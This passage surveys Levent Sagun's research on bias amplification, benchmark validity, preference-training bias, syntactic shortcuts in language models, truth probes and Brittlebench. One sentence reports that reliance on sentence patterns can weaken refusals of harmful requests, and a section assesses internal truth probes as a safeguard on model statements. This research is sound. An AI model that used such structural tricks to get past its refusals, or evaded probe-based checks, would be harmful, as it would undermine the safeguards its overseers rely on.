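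People may also find it hard to say what they want to test. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), researchers asked people involved with Kiva, a platform for small loans, what would help them judge whether its outcomes were fair. Most found this hard because definitions of fairness vary. Collecting examples might be easier than inventing a measure, but someone still has to decide which examples matter and what the right answers are.

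### Balanced data, unequal results

When a model worked worse for one group, researchers usually blamed either under-representation of that group in the training data or a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Some chest X-ray classifiers, for example, relied on traces of the scanner and failed at new hospitals. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) removed both problems and still found a performance gap between groups.

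They studied a form of bias amplification in which a model shows larger disparities between groups than its training data would suggest. To find the expected disparity, they trained a separate model on each group and took the difference in test accuracy, d̃. They then trained one model on both groups and measured the difference again, d. The amplification factor is k = d/d̃, and a value above 1 means training on both groups together widened the gap.

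Bell and Sagun ran a controlled test using the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. ResNet-18 easily told flowers from aquatic mammals but had trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They merged such pairs into one task with two answers, "A" for flowers and medium-sized mammals and "B" for aquatic mammals and carnivores. The easy and hard groups had the same number of pictures, and knowing a picture's group gave no hint of its answer. The network eventually classified every training picture correctly in both groups, but on new pictures the accuracy gap between the groups was larger than expected from training on each pair separately.

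Over 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. If k is read as a simple ratio, a gap of 10 points would become about 12 points with ResNet-18 and 8 with LeNet. The simpler models had poor accuracy overall and may just have failed both groups, so LeNet is not necessarily the fairer choice. Making ResNet-18 wider brought k down almost to 1. k peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early could make the disparity worse.

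Bell and Sagun next trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs in FairFace, a dataset with race labels chosen by annotators. They gave each racial group the same number of pictures and the same mix of ages. Training on all the groups together made the gap between black-labelled pictures and those of each other group larger than expected in all but one case. For white-labelled pictures, every gap was smaller than expected. Adding about 60 per cent more pictures of the black-labelled group, whose ages were harder for the model to estimate, unbalanced the data but reduced that group's disadvantage. Showing the existing pictures twice as often also helped, but less.

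### A theory of bias amplification

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, looked for a model simple enough to show mathematically when amplification occurs. Sagun was again a co-author. They measured each group's error instead of its accuracy and defined amplification as

|R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|,

where R₁ and R₂ are the errors on the two groups, f is the model trained on both, and f₁ and f₂ are the models trained separately.

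Their model is a linear version of the one in Sagun's triple-descent paper, with d inputs, a random first layer S that produces m features, and trainable weights η:

f(x) = xᵀSη.

A penalty λ discourages large weights. Each group has normally distributed inputs, its own level of label noise and its own true relation between inputs and labels. The team let d, m and the number of examples n grow together in fixed proportions, and used random matrix theory to derive a formula for each group's error in this limit. The main addition to the earlier theory is that the training data come from two groups instead of one population.

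The formula confirms that amplification can occur with groups of equal size and no spurious correlation, as in the earlier experiments. It also predicts the model sizes at which this happens. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, half from each group, and more input features than examples. Each separate model has 5,000 examples, so its double-descent peak falls at m = 5,000. The disparity between the separate models is very large there, and the ratio falls below 1. The shared model has 10,000 examples and peaks at m = 10,000, where the ratio rises well above 1. Amplification can therefore depend on model size because the shared model has twice as much data as either separate one, regardless of any preference for easy groups. Bell and Sagun had noticed this difference in data in their experiments, but doubted that it explained their results, because the separate models were more accurate on average.

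Double descent explains only some of the theory's results. When features outnumber examples, the ratio stays above 1 even for very large models, and it is highest when the numbers of features and examples are close. In a variant where only the minority group has certain extraneous features, the minority can still have a higher error no matter how large the model is.

In one example, Subramonian and colleagues coloured MNIST digits red or green at random and trained a network to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They gave 5 per cent of the red training digits and 25 per cent of the green ones the wrong label. Treating these rates as noise variances and setting the penalty close to zero, they calculated that label noise would add an error of 0.025V for a model trained only on red digits and 0.125V for one trained only on green, where V is the same for both and depends on the inputs and the size of the model.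 The other errors are the same for both colours and cancel, leaving an expected gap of 0.1V. A shared model learns one rule for both colours and can use the cleaner red labels to classify green digits, so its gap is close to zero. The theory predicts less disparity from shared training than from separate training, and a convolutional network behaved this way over ten random starts. This is modest support, because it tests the direction of the effect but not its size, in a case where sharing data should obviously help.

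The theory does not match the earlier experiments on early stopping. Subramonian and co-authors used a larger penalty to imitate shorter training and found almost no amplification at first. In over-parametrized models it then grew with training time, whereas in the earlier ResNet-18 experiments it peaked early and then declined. A linear model with a fixed first layer may leave out what causes the early peak in a deep network.

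The theory shows that balanced data cannot guarantee equal performance, and it gives reasons why model size matters. A company cannot use it alone to predict how large the disparity will be in a deployed system. The company would also need to know who belongs to which group, and to estimate each group's noise and how its features vary together. These estimates are hardest to get for small minorities. The theory's assumptions also differ from practice, since real data are often not normally distributed and real networks learn their features.

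### When benchmarks disagree

Researchers have developed many methods to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. Benchmarks usually score these methods by accuracy on the worst-performing group. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so models tend to do worst on birds shown against the opposite background. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined published results for 22 methods and found that the benchmarks often ranked them differently. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and scores on the two were negatively correlated.

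A ranking is useful only if the benchmark has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Nobody has a true ranking of the methods to check against, so the three researchers proposed indirect tests:

- **Failure of ordinary training.** A model trained simply to minimize average error should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for the methods to solve.
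- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores.
- **Convergent validity.** Benchmarks that measure similar things should rank methods similarly, and agreement should weaken as the benchmarks become less alike.

To judge how similar two benchmarks are, they compared an ordinary model with one that gives extra weight to small groups during training. Their statistic K is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the reweighted model gives to the right answers in the worst group to the probability that the ordinary model gives them. A high K means the spurious correlation accounts for much of the benchmark's difficulty. K rose when they artificially strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they blurred the backgrounds with noise.

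| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour of celebrities) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MultiNLI (logical relation between sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on altered backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations of accuracy in percentage points, and the last column shows how quickly agreement falls as the difference in K grows. ImageNetBG failed all three tests. MultiNLI failed only on convergent validity, which Bell and colleagues blamed on researchers using it for a purpose its makers never intended. Some margins were narrow. MetaShift, an image benchmark that they kept, had a spread between methods of only 2.95. Waterbirds' result in the comparison was also helped by the inclusion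 of Citybirds, a near copy that the team had made as a check.

They advised developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets, choosing this way did at least as well as choosing by average score, whether over all benchmarks or only the valid ones. But the gains were small, and on MetaShift the method chosen this way reached 72.3 per cent accuracy in the worst group, against 80 per cent for the method with the best average over valid benchmarks.

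CelebA passed the tests, but Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun said nobody should use it as a benchmark for this purpose, because it relies on outside annotators' binary gender labels. They also found a low K for Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs used in the 2022 indicators. Spurious correlations seem to explain little of the difficulty there, so methods designed to remove them may do little to improve image models' performance on photographs from poorer homes, where it is worst.

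## Language-model failures and the question of alignment, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Sagun gave a talk at FAIR on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The title listed on his CV consists of three questions: what alignment is, what is new about it, and whether you should work on it. That February he also spoke at *Towards a theory of artificial and biological neural networks*, a workshop at the Les Houches physics school in the French Alps. He discussed whether science for machine learning can be value-neutral. Biroli and Wyart, who had supervised his postdoctoral work, were also listed as speakers.

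In 2024 Sagun was an area chair, overseeing the review of submitted papers, for an AI safety workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). This was probably *Next Generation of AI Safety*, which Adina Williams helped organize and which included a paper by her, Sagun and three others. ICML (2024) described the workshop's aim as bringing together people who work on the safety and alignment of AI systems already in use. In 2025 he spoke at Microsoft Research in New York about what large language models (LLMs) can and cannot do and about the "AI Scientist", a common name for an LLM-based system meant to carry out research by itself.

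No slides or recordings of these talks seem to be public. The titles show which questions interested him, but not his answers or his views on AI regulation or extreme risks from AI. His papers from these years are more informative because they test specific ways language models fail.

### Preference training and gender-diverse people

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it trains on examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers often call this last stage "alignment", a narrower use of the word.

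Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, asked whether these later stages remove a model's bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. Sagun was the last of the eight authors. They found that the bias benchmarks used for leading chat models all covered men and women, but few covered gender-diverse people.

They studied a form of preference training called direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs no separate model to score answers, because it treats the change in an answer's probability as the score. Up to a constant factor, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

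r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the one that training started from. DPO raises the reward of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

The team compared four versions of each of four models: the pretrained base model, and the model after SFT, after DPO alone, and after both. They gave each of these 16 versions 90,000 prompts, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", which combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of stating one's gender. Each version generated five continuations per prompt, and a classifier labelled them as positive, neutral or negative about the person. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the continuations were negative for gender-diverse people than for men and women.

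| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

After both stages, the gap was wider than in the base model for three models and unchanged for the fourth. In the larger Llama model it more than tripled, and nearly all of that increase came from SFT. DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in the two Pythia models. Ovalle and colleagues also report a significant improvement in the smaller Llama model, but its change of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error. Continuations that became more negative often turned to social rejection, hardship or sex.

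The team suggested that the training data were partly the cause. Some preference data contain insults or other harmful material to show the model what it should refuse. DPO uses both the preferred and the rejected answer, but SFT uses only the preferred one, so a model trained with SFT has no rejected answer for comparison and may learn to repeat the harmful material. The team did not test this explanation.

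They then looked for bias in the reward itself, using 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences that were identical except that one was about a gender-diverse group and the other about a binary one. If the reward were unbiased, the gender-diverse version would score higher in about half the pairs. It scored higher in 58 to 83 per cent of pairs after DPO alone, and in 51 to 92 per cent after SFT and DPO.

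The two tests do not agree well. Adding SFT before DPO lowered this percentage in three of the four models, although it widened the gap in the written continuations in all four, possibly because the reward measures only how far DPO moved a sentence's probability and leaves out any bias the model already had when DPO began. The evidence that DPO preserves the reference model's bias is also weak, since the correlation between the two was at most 0.21 for the Llama models and zero or negative for Pythia.

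The continuations are the stronger evidence. They show that training a model to be helpful and harmless can leave a bias in place or make it worse, at least in fairly small models trained this way.

### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Sagun had already studied spurious correlations in image models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, examined whether language models connect a sentence's grammatical pattern (its sequence of parts of speech) with a subject area. If most questions built like "Where is Paris located?" are about geography, a model could use the pattern as a clue and rely less on the words. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" even to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

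For a controlled test, they took pairs of related items from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and gave each subject its own sentence pattern. One pattern always went with countries, for example, and another with artistic genres. They worded the sentences to state only that the two items were associated, which gave no other hint of the subject. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 such sentences, then tested each pair in its usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the usual pattern first.

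| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

With the training wording, moving a fact into another subject's pattern lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model lost the most. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, even though it should have changed the meaning. But random words in the same pattern reduced accuracy to between 13 and 24 per cent. The models therefore seem to have relied on both the pattern and reasonably normal wording, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of the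 experiment.

Shaib and colleagues next tested models as their developers had released them. In classifying the sentiment of tweets with prompts that used synonyms, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 85 per cent with familiar patterns to 48 per cent with unfamiliar ones, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 69 to 36 per cent. This comparison is less convincing because the team did not know which patterns each model had seen with which inputs. They instead counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it had not, but a prompt that nearly repeats a failed one will tend to fail again, whatever the cause. They called the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that OpenAI had trained it on the dataset. They did not test reasoning models.

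They also found that reliance on sentence patterns can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Do signals of truth survive rewording?

Some researchers have proposed checking a model's statements by looking at its internal activity instead of trusting its output. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity as the model processes a sentence to predict whether the sentence is true. Earlier work found that these probes could separate true statements from false ones quite well. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), by Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues including Sagun and Bell, tested whether this separation survives superficial changes to the sentence.

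They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and four sets of statements and questions. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the sentences, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They used a linear probe and a non-linear probe, and also asked the model whether a statement was true and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

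Earlier studies often trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, so a failure might mean only that the probe had learned the wrong rule. Haller and colleagues trained and tested new probes on the altered statements. If even these probes did badly, the difference between true and false had become harder to find inside the model.

They measured how unusual each statement was for the model by its perplexity. For a statement of N tokens (words or pieces of words) u₁, …, u_N, this is

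PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)).

A statement has high perplexity if the model gives low probability to each next token. For OLMo, whose training data are public, perplexity closely tracked how rare the statement's phrases were in those data.

The score for each method was the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, all three methods started at 0.96 or higher with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC then fell as the alterations made the statements more unusual. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, it fell about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly as on the full set, so a good benchmark score did not mean that the internal signal was robust. Robustness also varied by topic, with sociology and marketing doing fairly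 well and world history doing badly, but topics with more ordinary wording were not generally more robust.

Two alterations did not fit the general pattern. Translation weakened the signal without making the sentences more unusual by this measure, and negation had little effect on either with the non-linear probe. The size of the problem also varied greatly between models. A slope of 0 for AUC against perplexity would mean no loss, and the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B.

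These results are a problem for anyone who wants to use truth probes as a safeguard, since people make typos and phrase things in unexpected ways. The results are less informative about lying, because Haller and colleagues defined truth by the facts of the world, not by what a model internally treats as true, and so did not test whether a probe can catch a model stating something it represents as false.

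### Do stronger models have the same weaknesses?

Haller and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether these failures disappear as models improve. With the non-linear probe, the largest Llama model lost the signal fastest, but larger models did slightly better when asked directly. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more broadly in *Brittlebench*. Most of them worked at FAIR, and they thank Sagun for comments, but he is not an author.

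They altered the questions in eight standard benchmarks without changing the right answers, and tested eight main models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Llama models and three Qwen 3 models. The table shows results for four of them on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the average number of points lost under the most damaging alteration of that type, so the typical loss is smaller.

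| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to about 21 per cent, comes from putting characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. These characters hardly affected the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but changes to individual words reduced their performance about as much as that of the open-weight models. Averaged over the four types of change, the loss was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 and 11.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

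A single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and includes any change of order, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. It is still a reason not to choose a model on the basis of a small lead.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results came from wording rather than from difficulty. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

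Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

A question adds nothing to the second term if a model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right in half of the wordings. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the team ran each test only once, so it could not separate the effect of wording from random variation in the answers.

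Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. With Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss across three kinds of word change from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Brittlebench does not cover the stronger models released since. Its results suggest that models can nearly lose one kind of sensitivity as they improve but keep another, so a newer model needs its own test.

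### Present position

In April 2026 Sagun described himself on his home page as a research scientist at FAIR in Paris, with a focus on "contextualized measurement for AI governance". Under this heading he listed construct validity, brittleness, spurious correlations and fairness when conditions differ from those in training. He wrote on his CV that he wanted methods that show where models fail in context, rather than how they perform on benchmarks. On his home page he also named a doctoral student, Nicole Osayande, due to start in 2026.

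FAIR has changed during Sagun's time there. In July 2025, when Meta appointed a chief scientist for its new superintelligence laboratory, Fortune (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, one of Sagun's doctoral advisers, would remain chief scientist of FAIR. That November, Fortune (2025) cited a *Financial Times* report that LeCun planned to leave and found a company. LeCun has since left to start AMI Labs, according to AI Engineer's *AI research laboratory*, and Rob Fergus leads FAIR's longer-term research within Meta's reorganized AI operation.

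In March 2026, Meta was still recruiting for FAIR's Paris office. It advertised a post for basic research on large language models that also included work on products and frontier models (*Research Scientist, FAIR*, 2026). In April 2026, Sagun's home page still listed FAIR as his employer. Romanou and her co-authors thank him as a colleague in the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, though they may have shown him the draft much earlier.
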